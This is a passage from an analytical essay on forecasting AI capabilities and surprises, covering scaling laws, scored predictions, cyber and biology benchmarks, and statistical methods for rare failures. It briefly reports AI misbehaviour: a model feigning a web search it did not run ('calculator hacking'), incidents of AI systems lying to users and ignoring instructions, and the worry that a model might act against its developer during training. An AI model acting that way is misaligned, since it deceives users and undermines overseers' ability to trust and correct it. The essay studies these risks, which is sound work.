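Many standard benchmarks are multiple-choice, which adds another problem because scoring the answers weakens the relationship between performance and compute. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) followed individual questions through five families of models. On a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When the probability of the correct answer was divided by the total probability of all the options, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Converting the result into right-or-wrong marks weakened the relationship further.

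This is because the mark also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 4% and a plausible wrong one 3%, with the rest spread over everything else it might write. A larger model raises the correct option to 8%. It still gets the mark if the wrong option rises to 6%, but not if it rises to 9%. Predicting the 8% exactly is therefore not enough to predict the score.

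Smoother scoring doesn't solve this. The Brier score removed LaMDA's apparent jumps in the 2023 work on metrics, but here it was no more closely related to compute than the probabilities used to calculate it. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that researchers may be able to find scaling laws for the wrong answers too. A forecaster would then need one law for the correct answer and others for the wrong ones.

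### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 of them, or 39%, improved along a smooth, predictable curve. Small experimental choices also changed the results. One set of training data looked better than another when researchers measured loss on ordinary web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. Performance on a common-sense test followed an erratic curve in one laboratory's set-up and a clean one in another's.

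The paper sensibly limits its conclusion to current practice, because 39% is the share of tasks that fit a simple type of curve, and a task with an odd-shaped curve can still be predictable. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a small neural network to forecast from 144 past training runs. Given the first 20% of each new run, the network predicted accuracy over the remaining 80%.

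Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for standard S-shaped curves, even though the researchers gave the curves the true later loss. The network did equally well on 13 tasks it had not been trained on. Its 80% ranges contained the true result 78% of the time. The researchers conclude that the weakness of existing scaling laws comes from the narrow choice of curves and isn't fundamental.

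That may be too optimistic for dangerous abilities. Scores on these tasks didn't vary much. On MMLU, always predicting the average score from past runs would have missed by 3.9 points, compared with 2.0 for the network. About 90% of the improvement over S-shaped curves came from a flexible model of the accuracy already observed in the run. If accuracy is still zero, that record contains very little information. All the tasks also involved classification, which is quite unlike writing a working attack.

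*Prescriptive Scaling* mainly tested its boundary on newer models within the compute range of the older ones. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary missed its target by 2.2 percentage points. A flat line that ignored compute missed by 3.6 points, so knowing the compute helped only modestly.

Some failures at small scale may come from poor tuning. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 million to 34 million parameters using many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. With 4 or 16 combinations at each size, they found no usable scaling law for loss. With 64 they found a rough one, and with 256 an accurate one that still worked at 268 million parameters, eight times the largest size in the fit and about 60 times the compute. When they extended the curves much further, separate samples of training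 runs gave very different predictions, because small errors in the estimated floor of the curve came to dominate.

Lourie and colleagues also rely on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have matching abilities if they have equal perplexity, even if they differ in size or design. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. The finding holds even for abilities that are hard to know in advance. A forecaster is then in the position of MacIntyre's chess player with the identical twin. If someone has already tested an expensive model with a loss of 1.8, the forecaster can predict what a cheaper model with the same loss will be able to do. If no model has reached a given loss, the forecaster has no model to use for comparison.

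### Months of warning

Effective compute is currently growing tenfold to thirtyfold a year, so each method's forecasting range in compute can be roughly converted into time. The resulting times are optimistic, because part of that growth comes from new training methods, and a curve fitted to earlier models may not hold under those methods.

| Method | Reach beyond the fitted data | Equivalent time | Error |
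|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 2.6 times the compute | 3 to 5 months | 0.05% to 19% of the true success rate |
| Fine-tuning small models | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute | 2 to 8 months | Up to 0.1 units of loss |
| Neural predictor | The last 80% of a training run | Weeks or months | 2.0 percentage points on average |
| Boundary of best scores | Newer models, same compute | About 3 months | 2.2 percentage points in coverage |
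| Small-scale loss curves | About 60 times the compute | 14 to 21 months | Small for loss, but no forecast of abilities |

OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's task scores from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But Snell and colleagues point out that the smaller models had already begun to improve on those tasks. For abilities that still look absent, the longest warning anyone has demonstrated is a few months, which is far too short for a government that needs two years to pass a law.

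All of these methods require a named task, a stable training recipe and a signal above the noise. In the repeated-sampling experiment, some of the smallest models showed no signal even after 100,000 attempts. Training recipes also change. *Prescriptive Scaling* estimates from a fitted curve that the best maths score developers could get from a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in the data. A forecast based on model size alone would have missed this whole improvement.

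### Precursors that may not come first

Early-warning levels such as Google's alert thresholds help only if a milder skill, called a precursor, appears before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart object that nothing guarantees this order. Both skills could appear at the same time if a third factor causes them. The dangerous skill could also appear without the expected precursor. A better elicitation method could also improve both at once.

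Even if the precursor appears before the dangerous skill, the gap between them may be too short for a test to detect the precursor first. Suppose a developer runs tests each time effective compute has grown fourfold, and the dangerous skill needs three times the compute of its precursor. If the precursor is equally likely to appear at any point on a logarithmic scale of compute between two tests, the dangerous skill will arrive before the next test about 21% of the time. If it needs only 1.5 times the compute, the figure is about 71%.

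If the risk is misuse, finding a dangerous skill only after training may not be a disaster, because the developer can decide not to release the model. Barnett and Thiergart worry more about a model that acts against its developer's wishes. Such a model could do serious harm during training or internal use, so the developer needs the warning before the model exists.

The best reply is that forecasters can test for the dangerous skill itself under easier conditions, so they need no theory about which milder skill comes first. Repeated sampling can reveal rare successes at the real task. The hints that van Adrichem and colleagues used make the task easier, and fine-tuning brings the skill out in a weaker model. On APPS, for example, the Llama 2 models almost never succeeded unaided, but fine-tuning still moved the starting point in the usual way.

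If a common cause produces both the precursor and the dangerous skill, evaluators can try to measure that cause. This is plausible because Ruan and colleagues found a few shared factors behind many benchmark scores. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related method in which researchers choose easier proxy tasks whose scores correlate strongly with the later ability. It also cites a study that found emergent abilities harder to predict than others, but not entirely unpredictable.

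I find this reply convincing only for some causes.

The methods above can give some months of warning when a skill comes from applying more compute to a familiar recipe. Snell and colleagues caution that fine-tuning may work less well for tasks that combine many skills, as a long attack does. No one knows whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or only brings out a skill it already has. If the common cause is a new training method, evaluators have nothing to measure until somebody invents it. So Barnett and Thiergart are right that developers can't count on a precursor, but they haven't shown that warnings will usually be absent.

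### Hazards that nobody has named

Forecasters can't use sampling, hints or fine-tuning to test for a task that nobody has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart expect evaluators to overlook some dangers because AI models learn from very different material than people do. A language model that also trains on genetic data, for instance, might spot biological threats that human experts have missed. Barnett and Thiergart think the problem will get worse if models learn to acquire new skills by themselves, or if AI systems do research that human evaluators can no longer follow.

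If a new model has the same perplexity as an old one, a developer may be able to infer that the two have the same abilities. But if nobody tested the old model for a certain hazard, the developer learns nothing about that hazard in either model.

Identifying a hazard late is still very useful, because if developers have kept their earlier models, researchers can run a new test on several generations at once and find a trend within days. Ruan and colleagues did something similar with public models that other people had trained for other purposes. But if the newest model already passes the test, the trend comes too late to be a warning, even if it shows that someone with the same test could have predicted the danger a year earlier.

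## What the record of missed forecasts shows

There are now enough scored predictions about AI to examine why forecasters went wrong. Three tests help separate avoidable mistakes from surprises nobody could have foreseen.

1. Did anyone forecast the event from public information? If someone did, for good reasons, the evidence was available and the others missed or misread it.
2. Did the errors share a direction? Chance should make some forecasts too early and others too late, so a long run of errors in one direction suggests bias.
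3. Did people with more information do better? If so, at least part of the error came from missing knowledge.

These tests can only detect avoidable error. Even if all three find none, every forecaster may have lacked the same piece of evidence.

### Cotra's 24-hour forecast

METR measures the length of a software task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

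Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the horizon had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which pointed to somewhat under 20 hours. Cotra raised the figure to 24 because recent progress seemed possibly faster. Within weeks, an estimate put Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, at about 12 hours. Cotra concluded that the forecast was much too low.

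The 95% interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take a person. The old trend implied about 6 hours for Opus 4.6, which is inside the interval, so this measurement alone doesn't show that progress had sped up. Even at the old trend's pace, the horizon would reach about 35 hours by the end of the year if the true figure was 12, but only about 18 if it was 6, in which case Cotra's forecast would have been too high. But Cotra had other evidence. Of the 19 tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. In March Cotra guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

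The evidence for a higher forecast was public in January. Anyone who assumed the horizon would double every four months would have predicted 40 hours, Cotra's 80th percentile. So Cotra had considered a faster trend and probably gave it too little weight. A result just above the 80th percentile would have been only a mild surprise, since well-calibrated forecasters should see results above that level about a fifth of the time.

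Cotra had also made ten predictions about particular tasks. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews them as of mid-August and estimates that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than Cotra had expected. Maths was well ahead of the predictions, and AI systems had solved every problem in the year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Video and logistics were roughly on track, and no AI system was close to organising a wedding for 100 guests.

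### The forecasters who came closest

In Todd's October 2026 review, superforecasters' predictions lagged furthest behind actual AI progress, and those of AI company heads came closest to it. Todd suggests that when company leaders expected an event in six months, assuming it would take six to 18 months would have worked well.

Company leaders see unreleased models, so they could have forecast well because they had better information. But they also have commercial reasons to predict rapid progress, and when progress is rapid, people who always predict it look well informed. People outside the companies wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts. So public information was enough to make a fairly accurate forecast.

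FrontierMath allows a more direct comparison of forecasts. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on this benchmark by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasters on the same panel expected. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Around the start of 2025, the 421 people in a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* had given a median forecast of 40% for the end of that year. They had about eight months less evidence than Todd and were almost exactly right. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, but that half was no more accurate overall than the rest. This is some evidence against the possibility that the group did well only because its optimism suited this question.

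Todd also identifies two mistakes in forecasting method. One was to forecast roughly halfway between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster trend after it, when progress continued at the faster rate. The other was to think about scores in percentage points. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% in six months and later reaches 10%, adding two points every six months gives a forecast of 16% after another 18 months, while doubling every six months gives 80%, although growth has to slow as scores near 100%. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and made more accurate forecasts afterwards. This is better evidence of avoidable error than comparing different people's forecasts, because only the method and a few months of data had changed.

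The worst misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem. Todd had given such an advance a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had predicted it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

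Schmidt's forecast was correct, but it may have been luck, since many people were making forecasts. If 200 commentators each make an independent prediction with a 1% chance of coming true, there is an 87% chance that at least one will be right. To tell whether Schmidt had evidence that others overlooked, one would need to know the reasons for the forecast and how Schmidt's other predictions turned out.

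### Which way the errors point

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts on various subjects. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, language models then scored much higher than participants expected on three benchmarks, and superforecasters underestimated progress the most. They were not poor forecasters in general, since the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered other risks.

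The pattern recurred in 2025, when the institute asked experts about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

Forecasts made in 2022 and 2025 were both too low. A single unexpected breakthrough can't easily explain this, because the 2025 forecasters already knew about the breakthroughs that had followed the 2022 tournament. Either forecasters kept making the same mistake or new surprises kept pushing progress above their forecasts. Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, may have been one such surprise.

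Errors have not always pointed this way. Open Philanthropy cites a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions that found weak, inconclusive evidence of a bias towards expecting faster progress. Cotra's own forecasts for 2025 were too high on most benchmarks. The survey of 421 people also had mixed results:

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; reference solution = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | Very small |
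| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | Very small |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Will OpenAI raise its chemical, biological and nuclear risk level to "high"? | 30% chance | Yes | Too low |

The forecasts about dangerous abilities were too low, but there were only a few of them, and it is not very surprising when a single event with a 30% chance happens. Respondents' reasons suggest that they misjudged companies as well as models. Many thought developers would avoid publishing high scores on Cybench because they would attract scrutiny.

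### Two forecasts about biology

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study in which 46 experts and 22 superforecasters predicted when AI would match the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most expected this after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

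The median expert thought the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI reached this threshold. AI passed it within months of the survey, so many participants had probably misjudged how good existing models already were. Specialist knowledge of biology evidently didn't prevent this error, but testing the models might have corrected it.

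A second forecast was wrong in the opposite direction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of the 153 laboratory novices in the randomised trial would complete all three core tasks. Language models gave the novices little help in that trial.

| Group | Forecast with internet only | Forecast with internet and language models |
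|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists, who knew the work best, made the worst forecasts, mainly because they expected far too many beginners to succeed without any AI. Their median forecasts imply that language models would add about 10 percentage points to beginners' success rate, close to the 8 points implied by the superforecasters' medians. The groups were small, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but knowing more about virology clearly doesn't mean knowing more about how a beginner will cope in a laboratory.

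Forecasters expected too little of models on a written test and too much of them as laboratory assistants, so a general tendency to underrate AI can't explain both results. Someone who made both mistakes while forecasting the danger from biological weapons could have come close to the right answer by accident.

### Mythos Preview and the hacking trend

In a June 2026 analysis, Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Most test whether a model can build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a known software flaw. The index had risen roughly in a straight line since early 2025. Claude Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

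AISI had also underestimated the pace of progress. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026 it shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year, and both new models then substantially exceeded that pace. These errors were all underestimates, but they come from a short period and the same few models, and it was unclear whether the trend had changed or capabilities had made a single jump.

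Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, state that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to have its cybersecurity skills, and that they followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits.

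Skills that arise as a side effect can still be quite predictable, so this statement is not evidence that nobody could have predicted them. If hacking improves along with coding and reasoning, a forecaster can use progress in those fields to estimate it, much as Ruan and colleagues used a few shared factors to predict scores on harder tasks. Opus 4.6's two successes also showed that the skill was not entirely absent. The statement does rule out forecasting dangerous skills from a developer's list of training goals alone.

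People at Anthropic knew more than outsiders did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes early signs during training that Mythos Preview would have very strong general capabilities. Staff began using an early version widely on February 24, six weeks before the company announced the model. In March, Anthropic wrote publicly that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That was accurate, but an outsider who relied on it would not have known that Anthropic's staff were already using a much stronger model. The company attributes the gains it can identify to advances by its human researchers and keeps the details private.

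Outsiders therefore lacked knowledge that existed. It is harder to judge whether anyone could have forecast the jump before training, because signs that appear during training come too late to settle that question. This makes the jump's size, as seen before training, the best candidate here for an irreducible surprise, but a weak one, because Anthropic's researchers may have learned from small experiments what their advances would do.

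What the forecasters missed is also easy to overstate. Epoch AI found a clear jump in building exploits but not in finding flaws. In May 2026, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but spending on the search had also risen sharply. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked program that earlier AI tools had already examined.

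### Errors about the present

Several of these forecasts were wrong partly because forecasters started from incorrect baselines. The organisers of the 2025 survey told respondents that the best score on Cybench was 35%. A US government institute had already measured 45%, but the organisers didn't know this, as *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* acknowledges. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 percentage points. With the same rise from 45%, the forecast would have been 72% and missed by 10 points instead of 20.

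Forecasters who already expected very rapid progress had a more recent miss. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic that AI assistance was making progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given that less than a 4% chance. They considered several explanations for the miss but reached no strong conclusion.

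If their inference is right, even the most bullish forecasters underestimated the pace of progress. But METR dated the start of the faster pace at Anthropic to October 2025, so part of what surprised them in November had happened before they made the forecast in August. This part of the error was hard to avoid for an outsider with only public scores, but not for someone with access to the company.

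### Hindsight and early scoring

Warning signs look clearer after an event than before it. Opus 4.6's two Firefox exploits now look like a warning, but a fair test would also count the models that succeeded once or twice without a jump following. Epoch AI's cyber index has a similar weakness. By April 2026 models were scoring close to the maximum on many of the older benchmarks, and some of the tests that show Mythos Preview's lead became available only later, so a forecaster in March could not have drawn quite the same trend line.

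Early scoring also exaggerates how often people underestimate AI. A forecast of 32% by December is already too low if a model scores 40% in March, but nobody can show that a forecast of 90% was too high until December. If half of 100 forecasts will turn out too low and half too high, a reviewer in the summer might find 20 that were too low but couldn't yet find any that were too high. Cotra reviewed the 24-hour forecast ten months early, and in October Todd scored several predictions for the end of 2026. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in annual revenue for the leading AI companies may prove too high, but that won't be certain until the year ends.

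The 2025 survey avoids this problem because all its questions had the same deadline and the organisers scored them after that date. Some of its benchmark forecasts were too high and others were too low. The organisers of the 2022 tournament also scored questions after they had closed, and the AI forecasts on those questions were too low. So some of the evidence of bias doesn't depend on early scoring, but the evidence is weaker than the run of failed forecasts in 2026 suggests. It is weaker still for dangerous abilities, because almost all of it comes from a few models and two biology studies.

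## Forecasting how often surprises occur

An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn next year without knowing which ones. If it covers 100,000 houses and each has a 0.3% chance of a fire, it should expect about 300 fires. If the fires are independent, the total will usually fall between 265 and 335. The insurer can set its prices from that estimate.

Forecasters might be able to treat capability surprises in the same way. Farmer and Lafond did something similar for technology costs, estimating the likely size of future shocks without knowing their causes. A company that knows roughly how often surprises occur can prepare for them even if nobody can say what they will be.

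### The chance of a new kind of surprise

Past surprises can even help to estimate the chance of a surprise unlike any of them. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the method to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who worked at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre, in the 1940s. It estimates the missing mass, which is the total probability of all the kinds that have not yet appeared in a sample:

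missing mass ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of cases.

Suppose a researcher has recorded 40 capability surprises. Fourteen were in programming, 11 in mathematics and 9 in hacking, and the other 6 were each the only one of their kind. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is 6/40, or 15%.

This works because, if the process is stable, each of the 40 cases was equally likely to come last. Six of them are the only case of their kind, so any of those six would have been new if it had come last. The next case should therefore have about a 6 in 40 chance of being new.

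If ten surprises occur a year and each has a 15% chance of being of a new kind, there is an 80% chance that at least one in the next year will be. This estimate can help a company decide how much probability to assign to dangers missing from its list, which is where Knightian uncertainty arises.

But 40 cases are very few. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the average squared error of the estimate can be as high as about 0.61/n for n cases, so with 40 cases the typical error can be up to 12 percentage points. The chance of a new kind of surprise within the year is 26% if the true figure is 3%, and 96% if it is 27%.

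A firm guarantee needs far more data. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives developers a method for testing an AI system until the chance of a new kind of failure is acceptably low. In a trial on records of real work by coding agents, with the failures sorted into 538 kinds, it took about 3,000 work sessions on average to establish, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%, and nobody has a record of 3,000 capability surprises.

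The estimate is also least reliable for very rare dangers. If the true missing mass is 0.01% and a sample contains no unique cases, the estimate is zero, which is off by only 0.01 percentage points but makes a real danger look impossible. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no estimator can be consistent for every possible distribution, so forecasters have to assume something about how common the rare kinds are.

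### From a small test to a large deployment

A company may know which behaviour it fears but not how often it will occur. A test with 1,000 queries will probably miss a failure that happens once in 100,000, but a popular model answers far more than 100,000 queries every day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tried to predict such failures from small tests.

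They start from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the behaviour when someone sends that query once. A query that the model almost always refuses may still have a small chance of success. They turn each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests a simple pattern for the highest scores:

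ln(share of queries scoring above s) ≈ a × s + b,

where a and b are constants. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to queries too rare for the test to contain.

If the line holds, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −ln p for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. −ln p has then halved. If it keeps halving, the worst query in 10,000 will have a 1 in 100 chance and the worst in 100,000 a 1 in 10 chance. The formula has the same form as the one Hu and colleagues used for success rates, with the number of queries replacing model size.

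Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries about each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In a separate test, they predicted the chance of at least one harmful answer across as many as 500,000 queries. The forecasts therefore covered sets of queries at most about three orders of magnitude larger than the samples they were based on.

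For the worst query, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the 1.7 come from the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so even errors of a large factor were often small in absolute terms. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

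In a more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled full answers and checked them for useful information. In some cases, no test query had more than a 50% chance of success but at least one later query did. The method predicted 75% of these cases.

### How much the forecast depends on the assumed tail

A forecaster who extends a line beyond the data has to assume that the rarest queries follow the same pattern as the less rare ones. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows how little a test can establish without such an assumption. Suppose a tester tries each query once and 1% of the attempts succeed. Every query might have a 1% chance of success, or one query in a hundred might always work while the rest never do. Trying more queries once each would not distinguish these possibilities, but they lead to different results when each query is tried 100 times. In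 the first case, 63% of queries would succeed at least once, compared with only 1% in the second.

Jones and colleagues avoid the simplest version of this problem by measuring each query's probability, but they still have to assume the shape of the tail. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, found that such shapes are hard to measure. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to make extremely toxic outputs much more common relative to moderately toxic ones, but with 30,000 prompts the apparent change in the tail's shape was about thirty times smaller. The smaller sample contained 100 extreme values and had passed a standard check. Jones and colleagues fit their line to only ten extreme values. They have fewer numbers to estimate because they fix the tail's general shape in advance, but their forecast will be wrong if that shape is wrong.

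Jones and colleagues also drew their test queries and later queries from the same source, whereas real users change what they ask. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, checked forecasts against real use at OpenAI. They took conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, they counted the same misbehaviours in real conversations. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the true rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low and was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service.

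Assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by at least half. So some misbehaviour rates are fairly stable from one model to the next, which is what an insurer's approach needs. But Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. It is also poor at forecasting very rare failures, because a sample of a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations.

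### Rates that keep rising

Li and colleagues note that forecasting would be hopeless if the chance of a new failure could change arbitrarily between tests. Their method works because they test a fixed system on a fixed mix of tasks, so each discovery can only reduce the chance of finding something new. Across a series of increasingly capable models, that chance could also rise, and METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that the pace of improvement has increased.

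The rate of reported AI incidents can change quickly. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of reported cyberattacks in which attackers used or may have used AI, has 5 entries for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to November 17. A forecaster who expected the 2025 rate to hold would have predicted about 80 for 2026, while one who expected the count to triple again would have predicted 240. At the current pace, the year will end with about 200, so the second forecast is much closer.

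Forecasters can therefore still work with a changing rate if it changes regularly, but it may not. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that the Loss of Control Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the number in June. These included AI systems lying to users and ignoring instructions. One month's jump could be the start of a trend, a temporary rise or the result of better reporting.

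Forecasters can at least check whether the process that produces surprises is stable. Suppose that 5 of the 6 unique surprises in the invented record of 40 came among the last 10. If the process were stable, at least 5 would fall there only about 0.2% of the time. The forecaster should then suspect that new kinds of surprise have become more common and that 15% is too low, perhaps by a lot.

### Deciding what to count

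A Good-Turing estimate also depends on how the researcher sorts the cases. The estimate is 0% if all 40 surprises count as one kind, "AI did something sooner than expected", because no kind then occurs only once, and 100% if every surprise counts as its own kind. Li and colleagues therefore stress that their guarantee is only as useful as the definition of a new failure. They suggest counting a failure as new if the developer's existing fixes would not have prevented it, a sensible rule for deciding whether to release a model.

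The number of cases can vary just as much. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relays an Axios report of at least tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents, days after OpenAI spoke of dozens. The larger figure covers more than one company, and most of the incidents aren't known to have caused real-world harm. Anyone estimating a rate has to decide whether to count incidents with no known harm. *AI Hacking Incidents* grades its evidence and lists only 146 of its 289 entries as confirmed. It also warns that its totals depend on what people noticed and published, so a rising count may partly reflect closer attention.

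For capability surprises, the rule also has to include what people expected. A workable version would list thresholds and deadlines in advance, collect forecasts of whether AI will cross each threshold by its deadline, and count a surprise whenever AI does so after the median forecast put the probability below 10%. The scored forecasts from 2025 came close to this, because the organisers fixed the questions and deadlines beforehand. But the list can't include thresholds nobody has thought of. A researcher who adds those surprises afterwards has to judge what forecasters would have said, and hindsight can easily distort that judgement.

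### Many small surprises and one large one

A forecaster could know exactly how often surprises occur and still know little about how bad the worst one will be. Suppose nine surprises cost $1 million each and a tenth costs $10 billion. The average is about $1 billion, but someone who had seen only the first nine would have estimated $1 million. Li and colleagues note that if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited harm, no amount of sampling can put an upper bound on the expected harm.

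A record with no catastrophes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If none of 40 recorded surprises was catastrophic, the true share of catastrophic ones could still be as high as 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At ten surprises a year, a 7% share would mean a catastrophe about every 17 months. An insurer facing the same uncertainty can limit its losses by capping the payout on each claim, but there is no equivalent way to limit the harm an AI system does.

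### Whether the probability has any basis

The claim that some surprises are unforecastable in principle usually means that nobody could have described a certain surprise in advance or said when it would happen. Supporters of forecasting rates can reply that this could be true of every surprise while their number remained predictable, just as physicists can predict how many atoms in a large sample will decay but not which ones. A company can plan many precautions from the number alone. It can release models in stages, leave spare time in its safety schedule and keep a response team on call without knowing what the next surprise will be. If rates are reliable, the claim makes little practical difference to such decisions.

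The opposing view is that the rates themselves have no firm basis. To estimate a probability from past cases, a forecaster has to choose a reference class, the group of cases that count as similar. Suppose a company has released 20 models, of which 4 used a new training method. Two of those 4 brought surprises, and the other 16 models brought none. The next model will also use a new method. Its chance of a surprise is 10% based on all 20 releases, but 50% based on the 4 that used a new method. The smaller class is more relevant, but with only four cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

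In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make this objection to estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They say a car insurer's estimates might vary by about 20% depending on which past drivers it uses, which is accurate enough for its business. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that relates size to frequency. In their view, there is neither a suitable reference class nor a reliable theory for estimating the risk of extinction from AI.

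The range of estimates supports them. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) found that the initial probability of such an extinction by 2070 could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one chooses and combines reference classes. A forecaster's track record is little help either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better.

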